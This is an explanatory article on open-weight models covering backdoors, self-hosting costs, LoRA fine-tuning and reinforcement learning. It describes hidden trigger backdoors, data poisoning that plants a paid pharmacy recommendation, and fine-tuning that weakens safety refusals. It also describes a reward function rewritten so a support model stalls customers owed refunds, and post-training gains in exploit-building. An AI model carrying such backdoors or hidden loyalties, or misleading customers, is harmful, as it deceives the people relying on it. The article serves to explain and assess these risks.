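A downloaded model can also have behaviour that its holder never discovers. Whoever trains a model can teach it to act normally unless the prompt contains a particular phrase, called a trigger, which might make it write code with a security hole. This behaviour, called a backdoor, is spread through ordinary-looking weights, so there is no suspicious line of code to find. Small changes may be enough, since one study in CSET's sample found that minor edits to a single layer could lead to unaligned answers on subjects including biotechnology and finance.

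Trial and error can't rule out a hidden trigger. GLM-5.2 has a vocabulary of 154,880 tokens, so there are about 6 × 10²⁰ possible four-token triggers. Testing them all at a billion per second would take about 18,000 years. Researchers who hold the weights have better ways to search, but failing to find a trigger doesn't prove that the model has none.

Model-sharing sites scan uploaded files, mainly for malicious code. *A (Security) Primer for Open Source AI*, from the newsletter machinesagainsthumanity, cautions that a clean scan does not prove that a model behaves safely. The file under the same name may also change after the scan, so a careful user records the exact version. Cooley advises checking the history of any model that someone else has modified or passed on. Customers of closed models run the same risk of hidden behaviour and have fewer ways to look for it, but they know which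 company trained the model.

Finally, holders depend on the developer for a better successor. When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August, it offered the model only through its own services and promised the weights in two weeks. Other companies now host it, but nothing in GLM-5.2's licence obliged Z.ai to publish the next version. GLM-5.3 has the same base as GLM-5.2 and improved only through post-training, yet by Z.ai's own figures the score on Terminal-Bench 3.0, a test of long command-line tasks, rose from 4.6 to 28.3. Holders of GLM-5.2 were free to attempt the same improvement, but few have Z.ai's data, staff or computing power. If Chinese developers stopped publishing weights, for commercial reasons or because of China's proposed export rules, existing copies would still work but would gradually fall behind newer models.

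### The work a provider would have done

A company that moves from an API to its own copy of a model takes over jobs the provider used to do, which it may never have noticed. Cooley's list includes controlling access, maintaining and monitoring the model, guarding against inappropriate content, fixing security flaws, and complying with privacy and breach-notification rules. The company must also decide which employees can use the model, how long to keep their prompts and who may read them. If it doesn't log use, it will have little evidence to check if it later suspects an employee of misusing the model.

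Filtering is especially important when the model serves the public. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often, and in more detail, than the US models it tested, which ran with their developers' external safeguards switched on. A business that uses GLM-5.2 to run a public chatbot would have to install and test its own filter.

Patching covers both the software that runs the model, which can have security holes like any server program, and the model's weaknesses. When someone publishes a new jailbreak, an API provider can add a filter for every customer at once, while the holder of a private copy has to hear about it, work out whether it matters and fix it.

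A self-hosted model may also come without the promise, made by many hosted services, to cover a customer's legal costs if an answer infringes someone's copyright. Paying a third party to host the open-weight model is a compromise. The host may supply security, support and some contractual protection, but it also receives the prompts.

### When a private copy is cheaper

If hardware and staff cost a fixed F dollars a month and an API charges p dollars per million tokens, the API is cheaper for a user who needs fewer than F/p million tokens a month.

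For GLM-5.3, Z.ai charges $1.40 per million tokens of input and $4.40 per million tokens of output, according to a VentureBeat story summarized by the news site Techmeme. Doubleword, a company that hosts open-weight models, lists the same prices for its fastest service. For a workload with three input tokens to every output token, the average is

p = (3 × 1.40 + 4.40)/4 = $2.15 per million.

F varies much more, so the figures here are assumptions. Suppose a company rents eight H200 chips at $4.80 an hour each, or about $28,000 for a month of 730 hours, and spends another $15,000 on engineers' time. F is then $43,000, and the company breaks even at 43,000/2.15 = 20,000 million (20 billion) tokens a month, roughly the length of 150,000 novels.

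The company also has to keep its server busy. Suppose the server, running day and night, can process at most C = 30,000 million tokens a month in this mix. If the company uses a fraction u of that capacity, it pays F/(uC) per million tokens.

| How busy the server is | Tokens a month | Cost per million on the server | API bill for the same tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 30 billion | $1.43 | $64,500 |
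| 67% | 20 billion | $2.15 | $43,000 |
| 27% | 8.1 billion | $5.31 | $17,400 |
| 5% | 1.5 billion | $28.67 | $3,200 |

The third row describes an office that runs the server at full capacity for nine hours on each of 22 working days and leaves it idle otherwise. The office pays about two and a half times the API price. Returning the chips to the cloud company every evening would cut the monthly cost to about $22,600 at the same hourly rate, which is still more than the API bill. If better software doubled the server's capacity, the office would break even with the API with the server one-third busy.

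Overnight jobs could fill the server's idle hours, but renting is also cheaper for work that can wait. Doubleword charges half price if the customer accepts a delay of up to 24 hours. At that price, the break-even volume doubles to 40 billion tokens, more than this server can process. A host can charge this little partly because it serves many customers whose busy hours differ.

Self-hosting a smaller model is even harder to justify on cost alone. Doubleword sells GLM-5.3-Flash, which has 320 billion weights, at $0.15 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens, or about $0.24 per million tokens for the same mix. Even if half the chips were enough and F fell to $29,000, the company would have to process about 122 billion tokens a month to break even.

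The company would break even at a much lower volume if the alternative were one of the most expensive closed models. At $50 per million tokens, Fable 5's output alone would contribute $12.50 to the average price per million tokens in this mix, so the company would break even at 3.4 billion tokens or fewer. But most of that saving comes from choosing an open-weight model, and the company could also get it by renting GLM-5.3 from a host. The saving also depends on whether the cheaper model can do the job. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* reports that GLM-5.2 came second to Fable 5 in a public vote on web development. On a private programming test, however, CAISI found GLM-5.2 significantly weaker than Claude Opus 4.6, which had come out four months earlier.

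Recent price changes have made renting by the token more attractive. Phillips (2026) reports in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* that token prices fell during 2026 while the cost of renting AI chips rose. If chip rents in the example rose by a fifth and token prices fell by a fifth, the break-even volume would rise from 20 billion to about 28 billion tokens, close to the server's full capacity. A company that had bought its chips outright would avoid the higher rent. Phillips attributes the fall in token prices to cheaper open models and a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic, and argues that the industry's costs increasingly exceed what it can charge. If that is right, today's API prices may not last, and a company that can already run its own copy will be better placed to switch when they rise.

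## How LoRA fine-tuning changes a model

Fine-tuning was the most common use of open weights in CSET's sample of research papers, but retraining every weight of a large model takes far more hardware than running it. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, needs much less hardware than full retraining because it leaves the original weights unchanged and trains only a small set of added numbers, called an adapter.

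### From an example to an update

Suppose a clinic wants an assistant that reads patients' messages and suggests how soon each patient needs attention. A nurse checks every suggestion before anyone acts on it. The clinic could put its rules in a system prompt, but a long prompt adds to the cost of every message, and the model may apply the rules inconsistently. So the nurses write 2,000 invented messages, each paired with the answer they want the model to give. Every answer begins with "Emergency", "Today" or "Routine", followed by a reason in plain words. Training a model on pairs like these is called supervised fine-tuning.

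One invented patient reports a tight chest since breakfast and an aching left arm, and the nurses' answer begins with "Emergency". The training software runs the message through the model and reads its predictions. Suppose the model gives "Routine" a probability of 67 percent, "Today" 24 percent and "Emergency" 9 percent. It would usually label this emergency as routine.

The software turns the error into a single number, the loss. The calculation is the same as in distillation, except that the nurses, rather than a rented model, supply the correct answers. For each correct token, the software takes −log q, where q is the probability the model gives that token, and adds up the results. The model gives "Emergency" a probability of 9 percent, so the loss for that word is 2.41. At 100 percent, it would be zero.

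Next, the software works backwards through the layers and calculates how a small change in each weight w would alter the loss. This rate of change is called the gradient. The software then moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss:

w ← w − η ∂L/∂w.

The learning rate η sets the size of each update. If one update raised the probability of "Emergency" from 9 to 17 percent, the loss would fall to 1.77. In practice, the software averages the gradient over a batch of examples before each update. With batches of 32 and three passes through the data, the clinic's training would take about 190 updates.

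Training on a message about chest pain changes weights that help produce every answer, rather than adding a rule about chest pain. The update therefore also changes the answers to messages the nurses never thought of. This lets the assistant respond to new patients, but it can also have unintended effects.

### Two thin matrices

Most of a model's weights sit in large matrices. Take one matrix, W, with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or 16,777,216 numbers. Full fine-tuning can change all of them. LoRA, which Hu and colleagues introduced in 2021, relies on the idea that a useful change can be much simpler than the matrix it changes. It keeps W fixed and uses

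W′ = W + (α/r)BA

in its place. B has 4,096 rows and only r columns, while A has r rows and 4,096 columns. The number r is the rank, and α is a constant that scales the change.

As a small example, if B is the column (1, 2, 0) and A is the row (3, 0, 1), their product is a three-by-three matrix with the rows (3, 0, 1), (6, 0, 2) and (0, 0, 0). Six numbers determine all nine entries, but every row is a multiple of A. With a higher rank, LoRA adds several such products together, which allows a more varied change.

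At rank 16, B and A have 65,536 numbers each, for a total of 131,072, which is 0.78 percent as many as W has. When x, a list of 4,096 numbers, reaches this point in the model, the output is Wx + (α/r)B(Ax). A reduces the list to 16 numbers, and B expands those 16 into an adjustment to the output. The adapter can therefore respond to only 16 features of the input at this matrix, though it gets another 16 at every other matrix it covers. Training normally starts with random numbers in A and zeros in B, so BA is zero and the model's first answers are the same as the original's.

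LoRA takes much less memory than full fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning stores each weight, its gradient and, usually, two running averages that help set the size of the next step. If the weight takes two bytes and the other three numbers take four bytes each, a model with 8 billion weights needs 112 gigabytes. With LoRA, the frozen weights still take 16 gigabytes, but a rank-16 adapter for all the model's matrices has only about 44 million numbers. Storing these with their gradients and running averages adds about 0.6 gigabytes. Both methods also need memory for the text being processed. According to *LoRA Without Regret*, a September 2025 Thinking Machines article by John Schulman and colleagues, full fine-tuning usually requires about ten times as many chips as running the same model, while LoRA requires only slightly more than running it.

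LoRA reduces computation by less. For a square matrix W with N rows, each training pass normally takes N² multiplications to calculate the output, another N² to pass the error back to the previous layer and another N² to find the gradient for W. LoRA skips the gradient for W but adds 6Nr multiplications for the thin matrices. With N = 4,096 and r = 16, the total is about 67 percent of the original.

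After training, the clinic can merge the adapter into the original model by calculating W + (α/r)BA once for every matrix and saving the results. The merged model is the same size as the original and runs at the same speed, and its file looks like any other set of weights. Alternatively, the clinic can keep the adapter in a separate file of about 88 megabytes and load it alongside the 16-gigabyte original.

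Separate adapters suit a company with many customers, because one server can hold a single copy of the base model and apply a different adapter to each request, even within the same batch. Adapters for a hundred clinics would take up less than 9 gigabytes on top of the base model, whereas a hundred merged models would take up 1.6 terabytes. But an adapter is useless without its base model, because B and A describe changes to one particular set of weights.

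### When LoRA matches full fine-tuning

These savings would matter little if the resulting model were much worse, and SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that LoRA often gives lower-quality output than ordinary fine-tuning. To find out when that happens, researchers at Thinking Machines trained Llama 3 and Qwen3 models using LoRA with ranks from 1 to 512 and compared them with full fine-tuning. For the supervised tests, they used one data set of instructions and another of worked reasoning. They tried a range of learning rates in every condition so that a poorly chosen rate would not put either method at a disadvantage.

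With small and medium-sized data sets, LoRA learned as much from each example as full fine-tuning and ended at about the same loss. It also matched full fine-tuning in reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, even at rank 1. The best learning rate for LoRA was about ten times the best one for full fine-tuning, so anyone who switches methods and keeps the same learning rate will get a poor result. This may explain part of LoRA's mixed reputation.

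Results also depend on which matrices get an adapter. Each layer of these models has an attention part, which mixes information between positions in the text, and a part called the MLP, which processes each position separately and holds most of the weights. The 2021 paper recommended adapting only the attention matrices. Schulman's team found that this worked significantly worse than adapting only the MLP, even when the attention adapters had slightly more trainable numbers (250 million versus 240 million). Adapting both parts was no better than adapting the MLP alone.

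LoRA fell behind when the data set was too large for the adapter. The article offers a rough way to predict this. Earlier research suggests that a network can store about two bits per trained number, and ordinary text contains about one bit of information per token. If the clinic's 2,000 examples average 300 tokens each, they hold at most 600,000 bits. Even a rank-1 adapter for an 8-billion-weight Llama model, with about 3 million numbers, can store ten times that. A hospital group training the model on a billion tokens of medical literature would exceed the capacity of a rank-16 adapter, which is about 88 million bits. Training would continue but become less efficient. LoRA also fell behind in some tests with very large batches, and a higher rank didn't help. Since both methods did best with small batches, this may matter little in practice.

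Thinking Machines had a commercial interest in these findings, because it began selling LoRA training the following month. Others have since confirmed parts of them. mlsquare's *Reproducing LoRA without Regret* trained a 4-billion-weight Qwen3 model on 6,400 examples and also found that LoRA matched full fine-tuning and that the learning rates differed tenfold, although a data set this small is an easy test for LoRA. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) ran more than 3,000 experiments on 22 tasks and found that plain LoRA, with good settings, matched or beat most of its proposed improvements. It also found that the learning rate mattered far more than any other setting. In *Learning Rate Matters* (2026), one variant, PiSSA, reached at most 16.1 percent accuracy when only the batch size was adjusted, and about 20.6 percent when the learning rate was adjusted instead.

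Two other 2026 papers are less encouraging. *Procedural Knowledge Is Not Low-Rank* tested models on conversations that required following a multi-step procedure. A rank-32 LoRA reached a lower average loss than full fine-tuning, 0.81 against 0.89, yet behaved worse. The paper attributes this to LoRA learning the wording of the examples but not how to track the conversation's progress. On the later turns, LoRA's loss fell to 0.92 and then rose to 0.97, while the loss from full fine-tuning kept falling, from 2.01 to 1.00. LoRA's loss was still slightly lower at the end, so choosing by loss alone would have meant picking the worse model.

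This result casts some doubt on Thinking Machines' findings, because its supervised experiments measured loss and not the quality of the answers. The test used only 50 conversations, and another rank or learning rate might have done better, but the result matters for the clinic. An assistant that asks about the pain, then about the patient's medicines, and then decides has to keep track of the earlier answers, which is harder than sorting single messages. The nurses should test such an assistant on whole conversations.

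The other paper, *How to Fine-Tune a Reasoning Model?* (2026), challenges the common belief that LoRA protects a model's existing abilities because it leaves the original weights unchanged. After nine passes through the data with a rank-8 adapter, a reasoning model's scores dropped substantially on two tests of competitive programming, and it did significantly worse than a fully fine-tuned version. Rank 8 is low and nine passes is a lot, so the clinic's lighter training may not cause this damage. The original weights are still in the file, but the fine-tuned model always applies the adapter's changes to them, which can damage skills the training was not meant to affect.

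### Tinker

Thinking Machines launched Tinker, a training service, in October 2025 for customers who want to control the training method without managing a cluster of chips. The customer writes a short Python program that runs on an ordinary computer. The program sends Tinker a batch of examples, then calls functions that calculate the loss and gradients, update the adapter and generate sample answers from the new version. Tinker allocates the chips, schedules the work and, as *Fine-Tuning Simplified* describes, recovers if a chip crashes.

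Customers can also write their own loss. For the clinic, one wrong word at the start of an answer matters more than a clumsy reason, so it could use

L = − Σ cₜ log qₜ,

where qₜ is the probability of the correct token at position t, and cₜ is 5 for the urgency word and 1 for everything else. OpenAI's fine-tuning service, by contrast, offers a fixed choice of methods.

Tinker charges by the token for both training and answers. Three passes over the clinic's 600,000 tokens come to 1.8 million tokens. Thinking Machines' *Models & Pricing* listed the prices below in November 2026.

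| Base model | Total weights | Training price per million tokens | The clinic's training run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2.8 trillion | $32.00 | $57.60 |
| GLM-5.3 | 753 billion | $14.58 | $26.24 |
| Inkling | 975 billion | $5.61 | $10.10 |
| Inkling 2 Small | 594 billion | $1.50 | $2.70 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 9 billion | $1.46 | $2.63 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 21 billion | $0.40 | $0.71 |

The clinic would probably run the job several times with different settings and pay separately for test answers, at $4.68 per million output tokens on Inkling or $1.00 on Inkling 2 Small. The nurses' time will still cost far more than the computing. At five minutes per example, they need about 167 hours.

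They can't save that time by replacing the clinic's invented messages with real patients' messages, because Thinking Machines' *Service Terms of Use* (2026) forbid customers to upload health information. The terms also let the company review customers' data and use of the service, automatically or manually, and suspend an account immediately if it sees a security risk or a breach of its rules. The company promises not to train its own models on customers' data and claims no ownership of the changes customers make to its models. When an account closes, the customer normally has 30 days to download its work, but not if the company closed the account because the customer broke the rules.

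Tinker also retires old base models, after which nobody can train or run them on the service. In June 2026 it retired its Llama models, and in July it retired Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. A customer who had downloaded an adapter could continue using it elsewhere, because the weights of those models are public. Customers who had left their adapters on the service had reason to download them before the models were retired.

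### Inkling as a base for customization

Thinking Machines released its first model, Inkling, on 15 July 2026 and described it as "not the strongest overall model available today, open or closed". Axios reported in *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) that the company was concentrating on customization instead of trying to beat OpenAI and Anthropic on benchmarks. Inkling accepts text, images and audio, and the company trained it on a broad mix of tasks so that customers could adapt it to different uses. Willison welcomed it as a viable American contender among open-weight models and saw it mainly as a base for fine-tuning on Tinker.

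At its launch, Inkling was shown fine-tuning itself. Staff at Thinking Machines Lab asked it to become a model that never uses the letter "e", which prompting alone could not reliably achieve. Inkling wrote the training examples and a test, ran the job on Tinker and loaded the new weights. The company chose the demonstration, and the goal was easy to check, but the result means the 167 hours of writing may not be a lasting obstacle. The clinic's nurses could ask a model for a first draft of their 2,000 examples and spend their time correcting it.

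Running a downloaded copy of the full model takes at least 2 terabytes of chip memory, or 600 gigabytes for a compressed version, which eight H200 chips can hold, according to Thinking Machines' *Inkling Model Card* (2026). Few clinics have that hardware. The rest could leave the tuned model on Tinker and pay by the token, or choose a smaller base model. Thinking Machines' *Introducing Inkling 2 Mini* (2026) describes an open-weight model that can run on a laptop. It has about 26 billion weights and uses 3 billion of them for each token, according to Hugging Face's *Welcome Inkling 2 Mini* (2026).

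Inkling's licence, Apache 2.0, lets anyone use, change and redistribute the weights for any purpose, but Thinking Machines' *Model Acceptable Use Policy* (2026) adds a long list of prohibitions that cover the weights and "any modified version". The policy prohibits unlicensed medical advice and consequential medical decisions without appropriate human oversight, so the clinic needs its nurse to provide that oversight. It also forbids removing the model's safeguards to do something the policy prohibits. The model card warns against medical use without further fine-tuning, testing in the field concerned and human oversight.

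In *Apache-2.0 license clarification*, a discussion on Inkling's Hugging Face page, a user pointed out that the policy applies to the weights, not just the API. Someone else has posted an independent copy of Thinking Machines Lab's files under Apache 2.0 alone, noting that the policy is not part of that licence. A clinic that downloads this copy may never see the warning about medical advice.

### What the author of a small data set decides

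The nurses' 2,000 examples affect the assistant's tone and refusals as well as how urgent it considers a sore throat. If the example answers are short and kind, the assistant's answers will tend to be too. If they decline questions about doses and refer the patient to a nurse, the assistant will usually do the same. A different author could use as many examples to teach it to answer those questions, or to weaken refusals that the developer had trained into it. Fine-tuning can also change a model's skills, as it did for the Ohio State team whose chemistry model beat GPT-4 on many tasks.

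Hidden loyalties are harder to notice. Suppose 40 of the 2,000 answers recommend one particular pharmacy to patients with a cough, because its owner paid the person who compiled the file. The loss doesn't distinguish advertising from medical advice, so training makes both more probable. If those 40 are most of the examples about coughs, the assistant will probably learn the recommendation. A manager who reads 50 random examples has about a 36 percent chance of seeing none of the 40. Testing the finished assistant would help only if someone asked it about coughs and questioned why it kept recommending the same pharmacy.

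While the adapter stays on Tinker, Thinking Machines can still step in, as any API provider can. The company's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* therefore treats hosted fine-tuning as a stage between ordinary API access and a public release, though it acknowledges that fine-tuning gives customers more scope for misuse than an API that only answers prompts. The company's free API tier avoids that risk by forbidding customers to fine-tune its models or obtain their weights.

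Once the customer has downloaded it, the adapter is an 88-megabyte file. A colleague can copy it, or a sister clinic can load it, without the base model's developer or the host knowing. Hugging Face can count the derivatives that people publish on its site, but nobody has a count of those kept on private machines.

Merging hides the adapter further because it leaves a single set of weights and no separate adapter file. Someone who has both the original and the merged weights can subtract one from the other, and the pattern of differences may reveal that a low-rank adapter was used. The pattern will not show what the model learned from the adapter, and rounding the weights after merging makes the pattern harder to see. Copying a model can also lose records of its history. The independent copy of Inkling lists the version it came from, but Hugging Face's duplication tool had combined the files'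 history into a single entry.

Adapters can also be combined, so a list of files does not fully show what is in use. *Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory* (2026) examines whether adapters can serve as stores of facts that people train, swap and combine without retraining the whole model. A clinic might load one adapter for the model's manner, another for local services and a third for triage. Since all of them change the same matrices, two that behave well separately may not behave well together. Testing 20 adapters one at a time leaves all 190 possible pairs untested.

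## How reinforcement learning on open weights changes behaviour and ability

The clinic's nurses had to write 2,000 answers for their assistant to imitate. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own answers, and the trainer supplies only tasks and a rule for scoring the attempts, called the reward function. This suits work where a good result is easier to recognize than to produce, such as writing code that must pass a test. Whoever writes the reward function decides what the model is trained to achieve.

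### Eight attempts at one complaint

Suppose an online shop downloads an open-weight model to answer customers' messages and first trains it on simulated complaints. In one of them, a customer reports that a kettle arrived cracked and asks for a refund, which the shop's policy promises. The model attempts the task eight times, and the attempts differ because it picks its tokens partly at random. In two attempts, it finds the order and issues the refund. In the other six, it makes a mistake, such as quoting the wrong policy or asking again for a photograph the customer has already sent, and doesn't issue the refund.

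The shop's reward function gives 1 to an attempt that solves the customer's problem and 0 to any other. A widely used method, Group Relative Policy Optimization or GRPO, then compares each attempt with the rest of its group. If attempt i has the reward Rᵢ, its advantage is

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − m)/s,

where m is the mean of the group's rewards and s is their standard deviation. With two successes in eight, m is 0.25 and s is √(0.25 × 0.75), or 0.433. Each success therefore has an advantage of 0.75/0.433 = +1.73, and each failure has −0.25/0.433 = −0.58.

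The software calculates gradients much as it does in supervised fine-tuning, but multiplies each attempt's gradients by that attempt's advantage. The update makes the tokens of the two successful attempts more probable and those of the six failures less probable. The updated model then tries another batch of complaints. If all eight attempts at a task succeed, or all eight fail, every attempt scores the average and the model learns nothing from that task. The shop therefore needs complaints that the model already handles sometimes but not always.

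GRPO gives every token in an attempt the same advantage, so if the model insults the customer and then issues the refund, the update makes the insult more probable too. *Li²SAO* (2026) criticizes GRPO on this point, which matters most in long tasks with many separate decisions.

After many updates, the model may also lose skills or manners that the reward doesn't measure. To limit this, trainers often subtract a penalty for drifting from the starting model. For an attempt y, they replace the reward R(y) with

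R(y) − β log(π(y)/π₀(y)),

where π(y) is the probability that the current model gives the attempt, π₀(y) is the probability that the starting model gave it, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If training reached the best possible result under this rule, the probability of each attempt would be proportional to π₀(y) exp(R(y)/β). For the kettle complaint, the odds of success start at 1 to 3. At β = 0.5 they would rise by a factor of about 7.4, and the success rate would go from 25 to 71 percent. At β = 0.1 the model would succeed almost every time, but less would hold it to its old habits. The shop chooses β, and can set it to zero.

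### Rewarding avoided refunds

Suppose the shop's finance director changes one line of the reward function, so that an attempt scores 1 if it ends without a refund and 0 if it ends with one. The model, the complaint and the eight attempts stay the same. The mean reward is now 0.75, and the standard deviation is still 0.433.

| What the model did | Attempts | Advantage if the reward is "problem solved" | Advantage if the reward is "refund avoided" |
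|---|---|---|---|
| Issued the refund | 2 | +1.73 | −1.73 |
| Ended without a refund | 6 | −0.58 | +0.58 |

For this complaint the new reward is one minus the old, so every advantage changes sign. Training now makes the model more likely to quote the wrong policy or ask for the photograph again. Over thousands of complaints, it may learn more effective ways to make customers give up.

The two rewards agree on many other complaints. A customer whose parcel is late may only need a tracking number, not a refund. The finished model could therefore be pleasant and useful in most conversations and casual tests while stalling customers the shop owes money. With supervised fine-tuning, an inspector could at least read the example answers. Here nobody wrote an answer that misleads a customer, and the weights file doesn't include the reward function. The inspector would have to get the reward function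 from the shop or test the model on complaints that deserve refunds.

Most reward functions combine several aims, and the balance between them matters as much as the aims. *TUDUM* (2026) describes retraining the open-weight model Qwen3.5-27B to reason in Turkish. The reward function covered correct mathematics, correct format, consistent Turkish and reasonable length. According to the paper, too strong a language reward may compete with correctness. For example, if a correct answer earned 1 point and good Turkish earned 1.5, a wrong answer in Turkish would score higher than a correct one in English.

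### Why a small adapter can be enough

Thinking Machines' rank-1 adapters kept up with full fine-tuning in reinforcement learning. The company argues that this is because reinforcement learning gives the model little information to store. A pass-or-fail result contains at most one bit, however long the attempt, compared with roughly 300 bits in a 300-token written answer. Ten thousand problems with 32 attempts each would supply at most 320,000 bits, about a twentieth of what a rank-1 adapter for an 8-billion-weight Llama model can hold.

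The survey *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) repeats this argument and cites an earlier experiment in which adapters matched or slightly beat full fine-tuning when a 7-billion-weight model learned from human preferences. *SRPO* (2026) used a rank-128 adapter with 1.3 percent as many trainable weights as full fine-tuning and reached 97.8 percent of full fine-tuning's score on a 2024 mathematics exam. Full fine-tuning scored 73.3 percent on the 30-question exam, so the difference was about half a question.

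However, *SRPO* suggests that adapters do well with its method because the model gets feedback on every token, and so more information per attempt. The finding that small adapters work is better supported than either explanation of it, but the finding should not be generalised to all training on similar subjects. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) cites a 2024 comparison in which adapters of rank 16 and 64 fell behind full fine-tuning when a Llama 2 model learned code and mathematics from written examples.

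### How Z.ai trained GLM-5.3

GLM-5.3 has the same base as GLM-5.2, so comparing them shows how much post-training alone can improve a model. Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, includes these scores.

| Test | Task | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE | Long software projects | 46.2 | 66.9 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | Expert-level questions | 54.7 | 62.5 |
| CyberGym | Triggering known bugs in real software | 77.2 | 84.5 |
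| ExploitBench | Turning browser bugs into working attacks | 24.4 | 54.4 |
| ExploitGym, two-hour limit | Building exploits (tasks solved out of 869) | 29 | 105 |

Z.ai ran many of its tests itself, but *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the model also rose seven points on the general index of Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm.

Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 for a very long time on dozens of times as many long tasks as before, according to its announcement, as reported in *智谱发布GLM-5.3 后训练Scaling提升智能上界* (可, 2026). Each task took place in an environment, a simulated workplace with files and tools. In one task, the model had to find out why another model's training was running slowly, speed it up and prove that the results hadn't got worse. Some tasks resembled several days of work by a senior engineer, according to KrASIA, a business news site. Z.ai's developers couldn't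 build enough environments by hand, so they had AI agents do much of the work. *GLM 5.3*, a post by Baseten, which hosts the model, explains that some agents turned patterns from real jobs into environments and another checked that each task had a solution.

GRPO is awkward for tasks this long because a group of eight attempts has to wait for the slowest, and each attempt may need its own virtual computer. *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the method that Z.ai used for GLM-5.2 and kept for GLM-5.3. The model makes one attempt at each task, and a second model, called the value model, predicts the reward. In the simplest case, if the value model predicts 0.25 and the attempt earns 1, the advantage is the difference, 0.75. Training can use each attempt as soon as it ends. By then the main model may have changed,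 so the software ignores any token whose probability has moved too far since the model generated it. In the coding experiments, the limits were 0.2 times and 4 times the earlier probability.

The researchers tried the method on a Qwen3 model with 30 billion weights. Its score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, rose from 23.0 to 29.8 percent, compared with 27.0 percent for an improved form of GRPO. The difference is modest and comes from one benchmark. Hou and Li did the work as interns at Z.ai. *Dual-Loop Agent Specialization* (2026) adopted the same approach because repeated attempts were expensive, but explicitly did not conclude that it was better than GRPO in general.

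Accounts differ on whether Z.ai meant to make GLM-5.3 better at hacking. Z.ai calls the model's cyber skills "emergent" and says they grew faster than it expected. KrASIA reported that the skills appeared as Z.ai expanded the model's training on software work, and that the company had not trained a dedicated cybersecurity model. But Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reported that the company had deliberately let the model practise cyber tasks. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* suggests that Z.ai rewarded the model for finding flaws but didn't intend such a large rise in its ability to exploit them, which would reconcile the accounts. The scores are consistent with this explanation. ExploitBench rose by 30 points and CyberGym by seven, although CyberGym had less room to rise. Owners who train a model to find bugs in their own code should therefore test whether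 it has also become better at attacking other people's code.

### Whether the ability was already there

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities or makes it more reliable at using abilities it gained in pretraining. The answer affects how to judge a release of open weights. If reinforcement learning mostly draws out existing abilities, a developer can estimate what a model could become by testing it thoroughly before release, but if it adds many new ones, the limit depends on how much work later owners put into training.

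One way to investigate is to give both the starting model and the trained model many tries. As with repeated jailbreak attempts, a small chance of success on each try adds up. Suppose the starting model solves a problem 2 percent of the time and the trained model 60 percent of the time. On one try the trained model looks far more capable, but in 256 tries the starting model has a 99 percent chance of at least one success.

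*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue et al., 2025) compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning. The trained models solved more problems when each model had one try, but the base models overtook them when given enough tries, often hundreds. Training had made the models more reliable on problems they could already solve, and had apparently led them to abandon some unusual approaches that occasionally worked.

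*Spurious Rewards*, a 2025 paper by Shao and colleagues, reports that training a Qwen mathematics model with random rewards raised its score on a standard test by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Random rewards don't indicate which answers are correct, so the improvement must have come from something the model already had. They did little for Llama and OLMo models, which suggests that the effect depended on how Qwen's developers had trained their model.

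Nvidia researchers reached a different conclusion that year in *ProRL*. They trained a model with 1.5 billion weights for more than 2,000 steps on about 136,000 problems in mathematics, code, science and logic. On some puzzles, the trained model succeeded where the starting model had failed on every try. The gains were largest where the starting model was weakest, and on some mathematics tests the researchers saw little or no expansion in the range of problems the model could solve. Longer training on more varied problems may explain much of the difference between this result and Yue's.

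The 2026 evidence is mixed as well. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) cites two 2026 studies, by Shenfeld and colleagues and by Huan and colleagues, which found that reinforcement learning changes a model's internal representations less than supervised fine-tuning does. That fits the idea that reinforcement learning draws out existing ability, although a small internal change could still combine old skills into a new one. Hou and colleagues report large gains on BeyondAIME, a set of hard mathematics problems. The original Qwen3 model scored 63.0 percent without using the programming language Python. After supervised training to use Python, it scored 53.3 percent, and after reinforcement learning, 74.8 percent. Part of the gain from reinforcement learning therefore recovered what the model had lost in supervised training, and average scores on single tries can't show whether the rest reflects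 new ability.

On ExploitGym, GLM-5.2 solved 29 tasks in two hours and 39 in six, while GLM-5.3 solved 105 in two hours. If Z.ai tested both models in the same way, GLM-5.2 would not have shown the same skill with a little more time. But Z.ai's card gives single-attempt results, and six hours on one attempt is different from hundreds of fresh attempts. Anyone with enough computing power can test both models with repeated attempts, because their weights are public.

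Even that test wouldn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because a model can also learn skills from a teacher model that it would not have found by trial and error. Baseten says Z.ai's new training software supports distillation from several specialist models, in which a teacher grades each token of the student's own answer. Z.ai's own statements suggest that reinforcement learning draws out ability the model already has. Its page for the *GLM-5* series describes reinforcement learning as a way to make a competent pretrained model excellent, and 吕 (2026), in *不卷万亿参数，智谱GLM-5.3侧重编程能力与网络安全*, reports that the company thinks its current base model is still far from its limit.

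On balance, short runs on narrow tasks seem mainly to make a model more consistent, while long runs on varied tasks can probably produce skills that the base model almost never showed. The distinction often matters less in practice than in theory. If training raises a model's success rate on an attack from one in 1,000 to one in two, a model that was of little use to most attackers becomes dangerous, whether or not the skill is new.

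### What a small team can copy

Z.ai has not published how much computing GLM-5.3's training took, but most imitators would not have enough memory to repeat it. At the 14 bytes per weight used earlier for full fine-tuning, 753 billion weights need about 10.5 terabytes, or ten servers with eight H200 chips each. The value model can nearly double that. Z.ai also needs chips to generate the attempts, and software that sends those chips the new weights after each update.

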